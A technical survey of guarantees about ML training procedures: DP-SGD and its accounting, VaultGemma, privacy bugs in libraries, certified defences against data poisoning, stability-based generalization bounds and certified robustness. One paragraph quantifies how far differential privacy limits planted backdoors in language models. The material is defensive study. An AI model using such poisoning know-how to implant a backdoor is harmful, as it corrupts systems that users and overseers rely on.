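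Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, not of a finished model, because its definition compares probabilities across runs. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that black-box tests cannot verify that a training algorithm satisfies any such guarantee. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses trusted hardware to address the separate problem of convincing outsiders that a differentially private run took place.

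### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The standard way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Each training step has four parts:

1. Include each example in the batch independently with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch, and shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), of length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
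3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size.
4. Move the weights against this noisy average, and add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

Once each example's gradient is clipped to norm C, adding or removing one example shifts the sum by at most C, whatever the example contains. The noise hides a shift of that size. This argument doesn't depend on the architecture, the loss or the source of the data, so it holds for non-convex networks and for wrong labels. The guarantee protects one person's record even when an attacker has chosen all the others and can inspect the final weights. It requires a secret seed, since anyone who could reproduce the noise could subtract it. It also requires a positive δ, because the ratio between two shifted Gaussian curves grows without limit far from the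 centre.

Each training step weakens the privacy guarantee, and the effect adds up over thousands of steps. Random sampling keeps each step's effect small, because an example outside the batch has no influence on that step. Abadi and colleagues proved a tighter bound on the total by tracking the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how much more likely a result is under one dataset than under the other. Their method adds up the logarithms of this quantity's moments over all the steps and converts the total to ε and δ only at the end. For q = 1%, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε ≈ 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem. Apart from δ, one example can then make an outcome at most about 3.5 times more likely, instead of about 11,000 times.

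The total privacy loss depends only on q, σ, δ and the number of steps, so anyone can compute it before training, unlike the penalty in a compression bound. The same figure holds for every dataset and loss function. This gives DP-SGD the clearest procedure-level guarantee in practical use.

### Language models trained this way

Google's VaultGemma has 1 billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. In November 2026, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) still used it as the example of a privately pretrained model. Researchers also fine-tune larger models privately, but this doesn't protect the pretraining data.

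The noise in step 3 is the same size regardless of how many examples are in the batch, so it has less effect in large batches. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with batches averaging about 518,000 sequences. The protected unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The 13 trillion tokens of training data would fill about 12.7 billion such sequences, so δ is close to the limit that Abadi and colleagues recommend staying below, which is 1 divided by the number of sequences.

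Limiting each example's influence greatly reduces the model's quality. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. The first three rows come from *VaultGemma*. The last comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), in which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had each model write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of factual claims that the real articles supported.

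| Score (%) | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Supported claims in science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

The articles in the last row were all written after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 could not have. Ramesh and colleagues also taught invented facts to a small GPT-2 model over 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model recalled facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a procedure that reliably learned a fact from one sequence would violate the privacy guarantee for that sequence.

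In return, VaultGemma appears to memorize very little. Google prompted it with 50-token passages from about a million training samples and checked whether it reproduced the text that followed. Google found no exact or approximate memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some.

### What the guarantee is worth

The guarantee weakens quickly when several examples change together, because ε is multiplied by the number of examples changed. At pure ε = 2, changing ten examples can make an outcome up to e²⁰ (about 485 million) times more likely. This limit has no effect on an outcome whose probability was already at least one in 485 million, since a probability can't exceed 1.

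Ten sequences is not many for a language model. VaultGemma's data pipeline could sample the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For a one-sequence document sampled seven times, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Someone whose phone number appears on ten web pages gets practically no formal protection, although the memorization test suggests that actual leakage is far lower than the bound allows.

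The same arithmetic applies to poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples to create unwanted behaviour. Suppose a particular backdoor would arise in 1% of runs without the attacker. At ε = 2, one planted sequence can raise this to at most 7.4% and two to at most 55%, but with three the bound exceeds 100%. Sosnin and colleagues cite attacks that poison 1% of the training data, which here would be more than 120 million sequences.

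Differential privacy also implies uniform stability, and therefore generalization. For a loss between 0 and 1 and δ near zero, replacing one training example changes the expected loss by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). If ε = 0.1 for a replacement, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most 5 percentage points. VaultGemma's ε is for zeroing out one sequence. It doubles to 4 for a replacement, which raises the limit to 96 points and makes it nearly vacuous.

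None of this constrains behaviour that a model learns from the data as a whole. If millions of documents contain flattery, the model will learn to flatter with or without any particular one of them, and the definition requires only that the results be similar in both cases. A program that ignores its data and always returns the same harmful model is perfectly private, with ε = 0.

### Errors between the proof and the code

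Several widely used implementations turned out to be less private than their stated ε. DP-SGD's privacy proof assumes that each example enters each batch independently, but Abadi and colleagues noted that in practice one shuffles the data and cuts it into batches. Many later developers also shuffled their data but reported the ε for independent sampling. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues proved in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) that the ε for the two methods can differ substantially. Annamalai and colleagues measured the gap by attacking trained models. An attacker's success at telling two adjacent datasets apart gives a lower limit on the true ε. For one image classifier with a claimed ε of 1.0, this limit was 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000 it was 0.96, so that test found no violation. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) then made independent sampling practical for very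 large datasets, and VaultGemma adopted its method.

The limit also depends on clipping each gradient before dividing by the batch size. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes a version of DP-SGD that did these steps in the reverse order. With C = 1 and a batch of 100, a gradient of length 100 should contribute at most 0.01 to the average. In the faulty version it contributes 1, which is 100 times what the noise was meant to hide.

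The division itself can also weaken the privacy guarantee. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that many proofs analyse the noisy sum, while the code releases that sum divided by the actual or expected batch size. If the divisor depends on the number of examples, adding one example shrinks the noise slightly, by about 0.1% for 1,000 examples. An attacker could not detect this from one noisy number, but 100 million weights provide 100 million samples of the noise, enough for an attacker who knows the rest of the data to measure its scale to within about 0.007%. Wang and colleagues audited four implementations on small datasets, and all of them leaked more than the standard analysis allows. According to their analysis, the variant in recent versions of Opacus, Meta's library for private training, can give a significantly weaker guarantee even when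 the dataset is large, because it divides by the expected batch size rounded down. An earlier Opacus bug report had suggested that the problem is negligible for large datasets. Dividing by the expected batch size does not cause this problem under the zeroing-out definition, because the number of examples stays fixed.

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, looked for such errors more systematically. Their tool runs a program on two adjacent datasets with identical randomness and checks whether any intermediate value changes by more than the program declares. They found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. One function in the SmartNoise library removed extreme values from the data but then computed its result from the original data. One setting in Synthcity reduced the noise to zero.

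### Machine-checked privacy code

Proof assistants can rule out some of these errors. De Medeiros and colleagues built SampCert in Lean with over 12,000 lines of proof. It covers the rules for combining private computations and the programs that generate the noise, but not a training loop. Rounding in ordinary floating-point arithmetic can reveal the value that the noise should hide, and SampCert avoids rounding by drawing whole numbers with exact arithmetic. Amazon Web Services uses its noise generators in production.

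*Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (Sato, 2026) proves (ε, δ)-differential privacy for a simplified DP-SGD, including random sampling and clipping, in about 18,000 lines of Isabelle. The simplified program adds fresh noise for every example instead of once per batch, and it works with exact real numbers. The proven bound is much looser than the one standard accounting provides.

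Sato also reports a gap in a well-known lemma about sampling and gives a counterexample with a single-record dataset. When the sample leaves that record out, the program adds no noise and returns exactly zero, which reveals that the record was left out. The counterexample depends on adding noise to each example separately. The algorithm of Abadi and colleagues adds noise to the sum even when the batch is empty, so the counterexample does not show that DP-SGD itself is unsafe. Neither proof extends to VaultGemma, whose clipping and noise come from JAX Privacy, a conventional software library.

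## Computing every set of weights that training could reach

The stability bounds for gradient descent must cover every possible dataset, which makes them very loose for neural networks. A program can compute a tighter bound for one actual dataset. Given a list of permitted changes to the data, it works out step by step how far each weight could move, which gives a region containing the final weights for every permitted version of the dataset. Any property that holds throughout this region holds for every model that training could return from those versions.

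### Training with intervals

Abstract Gradient Training, the framework of Sosnin and colleagues, replaces each weight with an interval. The intervals start with zero width, at the initial weights. For each batch of examples, the program then does the following:

1. It runs each example through the network using interval arithmetic, which gives a range for every intermediate value and for the output.
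2. It works backwards through the network to get a range for each example's gradient.
3. It combines these into a range for the average gradient, allowing for the permitted changes to the data.
4. It subtracts the step size times this range from the weights' intervals.

After the last batch, the program runs new inputs through the network with the final intervals as weights. If the lowest possible score for one class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change could have altered the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples for which this check succeeds and the prediction is correct.

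Step 3 depends on which changes to a batch are allowed. If up to n examples might be missing, a weight's average gradient is highest when the n smallest values are dropped. If an attacker may replace n examples with anything, a single gradient could be arbitrarily large, so training has to clip each entry of each gradient to between −κ and κ. The replacements then add at most nκ to the sum. The certificate applies only to training that clips this way.

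Some of these calculations overstate the attacker's power. The program picks the worst n examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker would have to pick the same n for all of them. It also allows n changes in every batch. Both shortcuts can only enlarge the region, so the method remains sound.

Each certificate covers only one seed, because the initial weights, data order and training settings stay fixed. Sosnin and colleagues note that one could relax these assumptions, for instance by starting from wider intervals, but this takes more computation and gives looser results.

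### Two steps by hand

A model predicts wx and is trained with loss ½(wx − y)² on two examples, (1, 1) and (2, 2). Training starts at w = 0 and uses both examples at every step, with a step size of 0.1. The first label, y₁, is unreliable and could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The gradient is w − y₁ for the first example and 4w − 4 for the second.

At w = 0, the first gradient is between −1.5 and −0.5 and the second is −4. Their average is between −2.75 and −2.25, so the set of possible new weights is exactly [0.225, 0.275].

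In the second step, interval arithmetic puts w − y₁ between 0.225 − 1.5 = −1.275 and 0.275 − 0.5 = −0.225, and 4w − 4 between −3.1 and −2.9. Their average is between −2.1875 and −1.5625, so the new interval for w is [0.381, 0.494].

The true set is smaller. Following the label through both steps gives w = 0.35 + 0.0875·y₁, which ranges over [0.394, 0.481]. To reach 0.494, a run would have to start the second step at w = 0.275 but use a gradient calculated at w = 0.225, which is impossible because the first value requires a label of 1.5 and the second a label of 0.5. The interval's extra width can make a certificate fail. For the input x = 3, the prediction never exceeds 1.444, but the intervals only show that it is at most 1.481, so the method can't confirm that it stays below 1.46.

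The error grows with every step. The true set's width at each step is 0.75 times the previous width plus 0.05, because gradient descent pulls high weights down and low weights up. The interval's width follows the same formula, but with a multiplier of 1.25 instead of 0.75.

| Steps | True set of weights | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 to 0.275 | 0.225 to 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.394 to 0.481 | 0.381 to 0.494 |
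| 10 | 0.849 to 1.038 | 0.112 to 1.775 |
| 20 | 0.897 to 1.097 | −7.58 to 9.57 |

### How far intervals can go

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) showed in *FullCert* that this problem is general. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so a weight's interval can never shrink during training. Even with a convex loss, the intervals can start to diverge once they contain the best weights. Lorenz and colleagues therefore recommend taking few steps and keeping them small, but training with smaller steps requires more of them. In the example above, a step size of 0.01 needs about 114 steps to get as close to the optimum as ten steps of size 0.1, and the final interval is 3.1 wide instead of 1.7.

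FullCert covers attacks that can slightly shift every feature of every training example and of the test input. Lorenz and colleagues tested it on two tasks with two classes each, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. On Two-Moons, a set of points in two interleaved half-circles, certified accuracy was 75% for shifts of up to 0.001. On images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 from the MNIST dataset, it was 60% for shifts of up to 0.0001. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that shift is about a fortieth of one grey level. Results improved when training started from a model pretrained on 100 trusted examples, because the weights had less far to move. The software uses ordinary rounded arithmetic, so its results are not strictly sound, although Lorenz and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

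Sosnin and colleagues made intervals work on larger problems by using big batches and short training, often of only the last layers. One experiment fine-tuned a small image network to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones. The new data included drusen, a condition the network had not seen before. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen, and training changed only the final layer. The certified accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning unless an attacker could mislabel at least 600 scans per batch. This guarantee doesn't cover poisoning during pretraining. In a regression task on household electricity use, the bounds on a network with 50 hidden units remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 examples in a batch.

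The intervals typically add less computation than one more ordinary training run. But *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bounds can become vacuous within a few steps, especially in tasks with many classes. To handle all ten MNIST digits, Sosnin and colleagues had to compress each image to 32 numbers. They then compared their certificates with those of partition aggregation, a defence that splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and takes a majority vote, so one flipped label can change at most one vote. With 3,000 models, this defence gave stronger guarantees in every test, but it took about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for the intervals. It also replaces the original training procedure.

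The same calculation has uses outside security. If removing any n training examples would leave a prediction unchanged, a company can keep serving that prediction without retraining while up to n people ask for their data to be deleted. The calculation can also reduce the noise needed to make individual predictions differentially private, because a prediction needs less noise where the intervals show it is stable. On three tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews, this kept accuracy almost unchanged at values of the privacy parameter ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed.

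### Tighter bounds at higher cost

The intervals are loose because they do not record how quantities depend on each other. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) keeps these dependencies within each training step by writing the step as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For example, a variable that is 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU unit is on. A solver then finds the lowest and highest values that each weight could have after the step.

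In the hand-worked example, this method gives exactly [0.394, 0.481] after two steps, because the solver must use the same w in the gradient and in the update. It still lets the label change between steps, but that makes no difference here because a higher label raises the weight both times. The method also allows more detailed descriptions of what may change, such as a measurement that can only be too low or a category that someone may have recorded wrongly. Lorenz and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods for larger perturbations.

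The method must solve two optimization problems per weight per step, so a network with 10,000 weights trained for 100 steps would need two million of them. After each step, the method keeps only a separate range for each weight, which discards information about how the weights vary together.

An experiment by Sosnin and colleagues shows how much this matters. They trained a classifier with ten weights for 14 steps on 128 points from the two half-circles (also called half-moons), where one label might be flipped. The table gives the total width of the ten final intervals, with the computing time in brackets. The linear program is a simplified version of the exact problem that is easier to solve.

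| Steps solved together | Intervals | Linear program | Exact program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 339.7 (2 seconds) | 311.3 (1 minute) | 198.5 (5 minutes) |
| 5 | – | 243.7 (1.4 minutes) | 52.2 (15 hours) |
| All 14 | – | 207.7 (2.6 minutes) | 15.3 (54 minutes) |

Exact reasoning within single steps, as in MIBP-Cert, narrows the bound by less than half. Solving all 14 steps together makes it another 13 times narrower. This also took less time than solving five steps at once, which requires more separate problems. Sosnin and colleagues checked the intervals by retraining the classifier for every possible flip, and each end of each interval matched a real run. Retraining is the simpler method here because there are only 128 possible flips. Solvers are more useful when the changes are continuous or too numerous to list.

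Even exact ranges for the weights lose some information, because not every combination of values within them can occur. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the attack, the whole training run and the final test into one optimization problem. A solver searches for the attack that causes the most test errors. Any attack it finds is a real one, and it also maintains an upper limit on the errors that any attack could cause. When the worst attack found reaches that limit, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

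The experiments covered only models with a single linear layer, trained on 80 to 320 examples, with a limit of one hour per problem. For 100 half-moons points, the solver could prove it had found the worst attack only when five or fewer labels were flipped. Such a proof has to rule out about 75 million ways of choosing five labels, or 1.2 billion ways of choosing six. Interval methods certified 0% of test examples in all of these settings, partly because the datasets were so small that each training example had a large influence.

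Mohgaonkar and colleagues get exact answers for far more data by studying infinitely wide networks, whose training is equivalent to a simpler method called a kernel machine. With strong enough regularization (a penalty that limits how closely the model fits the data), each training example pushes the prediction toward its own label by an amount that depends on its similarity to the new input. The best attack is then to flip the labels of the most influential examples first. Suppose there are two classes and four examples support the predicted one with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 8. Flipping the first label turns its 3 into −3, which lowers the total to 2. Flipping one of the next two then lowers it to −2, so changing the prediction takes at least two flips.

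On CIFAR-10, this method certified some predictions with 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, while the original version of partition aggregation certified none beyond 500. The two approaches can also be combined. With a different training loss, a vote among ten models whose individual robustness was known withstood a median of 219 flips, compared with 173 for a vote among 1,000 models.

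These guarantees are exact only at infinite width. With high probability, the output of a network whose narrowest layer has w units differs from that of the kernel machine by an amount that shrinks roughly like ln w/√w. The CIFAR-10 network was also very simple, with one hidden layer and no non-linear activation. Its inputs were features from a separate model trained on the unlabelled images, so most of the difficult learning happened before the training that the certificate covers.

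### From reachable weights to generalization

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use reachable weights to bound the generalization gap. Instead of uniform stability, which takes the worst case over all datasets, they start from dataset-specific stability, which keeps the observed dataset S. In its on-average form, it is

ε(S) = maxᵢ E_z [ sup_z′ ( ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z) ) ],

where ℓ is the loss and S⁽ⁱ⁾ is S with its i-th example replaced by z′. For each new example z, one finds the replacement that changes the loss most, then averages over z and takes the worst i. Abstract Gradient Training gives an upper limit on this quantity. It computes the weights that training could reach with one replacement, and then the range of losses on z over all those weights. The change in loss can't exceed the width of that range.

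This number describes only one dataset. The expected generalization gap is at most the average of ε(S) over all the datasets that the source might have produced, and the observed one might be unusually stable. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore use a smooth upper bound, an idea from differential privacy, that also takes account of other datasets S*:

B(S) = sup_S* ε(S*) · e^(−β·d(S, S*)).

Here d(S, S*) is the number of examples in which the two datasets differ, so datasets further from S count for less. Replacing one example in S changes each of these distances by at most 1, and so changes ln B(S) by at most β. A quantity that depends only slightly on each of many independent examples is usually close to its average. McDiarmid's inequality, a generalization of Hoeffding's, makes this precise, and it leads to the main theorem. With probability at least 1−δ over the observed dataset of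 n examples,

expected gap ≤ B(S) · exp( β√(n·ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8 ).

The choice of β must not depend on the data. With β = 1/√n and δ = 5%, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any n. A larger β would reduce the influence of distant datasets but increase this factor.

B(S) involves every possible dataset, but a few runs of Abstract Gradient Training are enough for a valid bound on it. If S* differs from S in k examples, then S* and any dataset one replacement away from it are both within k+1 replacements of S, so a single run that allows k+1 replacements covers both. That run also covers all smaller numbers of replacements, so there is no need for a separate run for every k, though more runs make the bound tighter.

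One run has to allow all n examples to be replaced with anything. Clipping keeps the set of reachable weights bounded even then. For example, with a step size of 0.05, gradient entries clipped to 0.1 and 200 steps, no weight can end up more than 1 away from its starting value. The resulting bound on the loss may be loose, but for n = 500 the theorem multiplies it by e^(−√500), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, for datasets that share no examples with S.

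This theorem requires the losses over the reachable weights to stay within a finite range, which the program checks. Unlike the formula of Hardt and colleagues, it doesn't require the loss to be convex or smooth.

### What the experiments covered

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker trained small classifiers, most of them with one hidden layer of 16 units. The half-moons experiments used up to 10,000 training points when comparing dataset sizes. The other tasks used 500 training examples each:

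- For MNIST, the classifier separated odd digits from even ones, using 50 numbers computed from each image.
- For ImageNet, it separated five kinds of animal from five kinds of vehicle, using features from a fixed, pretrained image network.
- For language models, it detected hate speech in tweets, using the internal representations of Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B or Llama-3.2-1B. The language models themselves did not change.

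The new bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier sound ones. They were also competitive with estimates that replace unknown constants with measured values, which means those estimates are not guaranteed to hold. On the half-moons dataset, one such estimate repeatedly fell below the true gap. Computing a bound from 100 different numbers of replacements took two to four seconds for a model trained for 100 steps.

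The bounds have the same weaknesses as the intervals used to compute them. On ImageNet features, they loosened as the number of hidden layers rose from one to five, and longer training also loosens them. Stronger clipping tightened them. A tighter bound therefore doesn't always mean that the model generalizes better, because the intervals may just have grown less.

Like other stability bounds, the theorem limits only the expected gap, so the gap for a particular trained model could be larger. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker sketch a bound for an individual model, but it multiplies the largest possible spread in loss over all reachable weights by 1 + √(2n·ln(1/δ)), which is about 56 for n = 500 and δ = 5%.

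For a single finished model, ordinary testing is again more informative. The on-average bounds already use a separate validation set, with 1,000 labelled examples in the MNIST and ImageNet experiments. Testing the finished classifier on those examples would guarantee, by Hoeffding's inequality and with 95% confidence, that its true error rate is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured one. The theorem adds a statement about the training procedure, which covers retraining on a new sample of the same size from the same source, but only with the same seed.

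## Certified training and constraints that hold for all weights

Certified training usually means training a network so that one can later prove that small changes to an input won't change its answer. Unlike the proofs in the previous section, this proof is about one finished network rather than a training run, despite the name. Other properties hold for every network that training could return, because the architecture enforces them whatever the weights are.

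### Training against a worst-case bound

Image classifiers can misclassify adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice. A classifier is locally robust around an image if it classifies every nearby image correctly. Nearby here means that no colour value differs from the original by more than ε. At ε = 2/255, each value may change by up to two of its 255 steps.

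The ideal training loss would be the highest loss anywhere in this region, but computing it is as hard as verifying the network. Adversarial training instead searches at each step for a damaging change to the image and trains on the altered version, whose loss may be below the worst case but never above it. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained a network this way on CIFAR-10. It classified 88.7% of test images correctly, and 72.4% under strong attacks at ε = 2/255. But their verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

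Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst loss instead. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), does the same arithmetic as Abstract Gradient Training, but with fixed weights and intervals for the inputs. If a layer computes Wx + b, inputs within ε of x give an output interval centred on Wx + b that extends |W|ε to each side, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

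A small example has the input (0.4, 0.3), ε = 0.1, and a layer that computes a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both outputs have a half-width of 0.2, so a₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and a₂ between −0.1 and 0.3. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and cuts the second to between 0 and 0.3. The resulting values are the scores of the correct class and the only other class, respectively. The margin z, the first score minus the second, is then at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Since this is positive, no permitted change to the input can change the predicted class.

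The usual loss for two classes is ln(1 + e^(−z)). At the original input, the margin z is 0.6 and the loss is 0.44. The true worst margin is 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.51, while the interval bound of 0.2 gives 0.60. The interval bound is again too pessimistic because it does not account for both scores depending on x₁. At ε = 0.2 the bound falls to −0.2 and the check fails, although the true margin never drops below 0.2.

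Training on the interval loss favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. This makes the network easy to verify, but it also restricts it severely, since the intervals' error grows exponentially with depth. Later methods therefore loosen the restriction:

- CROWN-IBP keeps intervals for the inner layers but tightens the final bound by tracking how the outputs depend on earlier layers. Tighter bounds often give worse networks, however, because they make the loss less smooth and harder to minimize.
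- SABR first searches for a damaging input, as adversarial training does, and then computes intervals only for a small box around it.
- MTL-IBP adds the two losses, with weight 1−α on the adversarial loss and α on the interval loss. In the example above, α = 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.56.

The losses in SABR and MTL-IBP are no longer upper bounds. The final certificates are still sound because a separate verifier produces them after training, but that verifier needs much more computation. For a CIFAR-10 network that Mao and colleagues trained with MTL-IBP at α = 0.01, interval bounds alone certified 0.62% of test images. A complete verifier, which splits the problem into cases according to which ReLU units are on, certified 64.41%. Training took about 10 hours and certification about 75. Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a major bottleneck, and their 2026 contest included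 60 hard problems from MTL-IBP networks.

### How much accuracy it costs

The table gives recent results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly and have a robustness proof. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small images, and ImageNet64 is ImageNet with the images scaled down.

| Dataset and ε | Method | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy with ordinary training (%) |
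|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 | 64.54 | 91.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 91.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 | 91.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 | 91.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75 | 30.67 | 47.96 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62 | 14.12 | – |

The retuned figures come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), and the last column comes from Mao and colleagues. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which trains a certifiable network partly to imitate an adversarially trained teacher network. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), trains the network to imitate the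 teacher's internal features instead. SortNet, which Melis and colleagues include for comparison, is one of the Lipschitz networks described below.

On CIFAR-10, certified training lowers accuracy by about 11 points at the smaller ε and 38 at the larger. Progress at the larger ε has almost stopped. Kaulen and colleagues carefully tuned plain IBP, a method from 2018, and it reached 50.98% accuracy and 35.35% certified accuracy at that ε, close to AD-CERT's results.

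Even these figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues followed common practice and chose the settings for their main results using the test images. When they chose the settings using separate images instead, the trade-offs between accuracy and certified accuracy were almost always worse.

### The certificate belongs to one network

Each of these certificates applies to one trained network and doesn't carry over when the network is retrained. Mao and colleagues trained six CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different certified training method. Of the 10,000 test images, 4,311 were certified for all six networks and 2,350 for none. For the remaining third, whether an image was certified depended on the network.

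Repeated runs of one method give similar certified accuracy. Over three seeds, MTL-IBP averaged 64.00% at ε = 2/255, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. But this consistency has only been observed, and no theorem rules out a run in which almost no inputs can be verified. It may also look stronger in published tables than it is, since Mao and colleagues report that earlier work ran three seeds and published only the best result.

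The generalization bounds from earlier sections apply here in principle, with a loss of 1 for each example that has no certificate for its correct label and 0 for the rest. But they limit only the gap between certified accuracy on training images and on new images, so both could still be low.

The proof may not cover the deployed network. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) explains that verifiers typically analyse an exported copy. If the export changes how the network pads the edges of an image, for instance, the certificate is valid for a different function than the deployed network computes.

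### Layers that cannot amplify a change

A function f is L-Lipschitz if ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. This means f never stretches a distance by more than a factor of L. If every layer of a network is 1-Lipschitz, the whole network is too, because no layer increases the distance between two inputs.

A layer with an orthogonal weight matrix and ReLU activations never increases the distance between two inputs. The matrix rotates or reflects both inputs, which preserves the distance between them, the bias shifts both results equally, and ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. One way to keep the matrix orthogonal throughout training is to compute it from another square matrix A, whose entries can take any values. Let K = A − Aᵀ. Then Kᵀ = −K, so the matrix exponential e^K satisfies (e^K)ᵀe^K = e^(−K)e^K = I, which means e^K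 is orthogonal. In two dimensions, e^K is a rotation, and gradient descent on A can produce any angle.

The certified radius follows in a few lines. Let F be the 1-Lipschitz network, and let m be the margin by which the winning score F_y(x) exceeds the second-highest. Suppose the input changes by δ. For any other class j, the difference F_y − F_j is the product of the score vector with a vector containing one 1, one −1 and otherwise zeros, which has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this difference changes by at most

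√2 · ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ √2 · ‖δ‖.

Class y's score was at least m above every other score before the change, so class y still wins whenever ‖δ‖ < m/√2. If the top two scores are 1.5 and 0.8, the margin is 0.7 and the radius is about 0.49. For a CIFAR-10 image with values from 0 to 1, this radius would allow a change of about 2/255 in all 3,072 values, or a larger change in a few of them.

The theorem holds for every dataset, seed and input, and at every moment during training. It needs no verifier, since running the network once gives the margin. It does not determine the size of the margin or whether the winning class is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that if a model is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees only that the model stays wrong on nearby inputs. Certified accuracy must therefore still be measured for each network.

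Ordinary networks built from standard layers other than attention are also Lipschitz, but their Lipschitz constant is usually too large to be useful. If each of seven layers can stretch distances by up to a factor of 3, the combined bound is 2,187 and the radius in the example shrinks to 0.0002.

Building in the constraint limits what a network can compute. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a single-channel image convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly flipping its sign. Their architecture therefore replaces convolutions with shifts. It also avoids attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions, because attention has no straightforward Lipschitz bound. They scaled the architecture to between one and two billion weights on ImageNet, whereas most earlier Lipschitz networks had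 at most 32 million, and certified accuracy was up to 8% higher at radius 1.

Hu and colleagues save computation by approximating the matrix exponential and restoring exact orthogonality once per pass through the data. Their layers are only nearly orthogonal between corrections, so they do not strictly satisfy the constraint at every moment of training.

### Constraints on the output

A final layer can also force the output to satisfy a constraint. If a network recommends a drug dose that must stay between 0 and 10 units, the last step can compute 10/(1 + e^(−v)) from the raw output v, which keeps the dose within the limits for any choice of weights. If several flows must add up to zero, the last step can subtract their average from each, so raw values of 3, 1 and −1 become 2, 0 and −2. For a set of linear limits, the last step can return the point nearest to the raw output that satisfies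 all of them, which requires solving a small optimization problem for each prediction.

These guarantees cover every run and every input, but the formula may leave out most of what matters. For example, a network can satisfy a dose limit and still recommend 9 units to a patient who needs 2.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee for any classifier f, including one with no Lipschitz constraint. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that f chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if this class has probability at least p > 1/2 under the noise, the smoothed answer stays the same for every change shorter than

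R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution.

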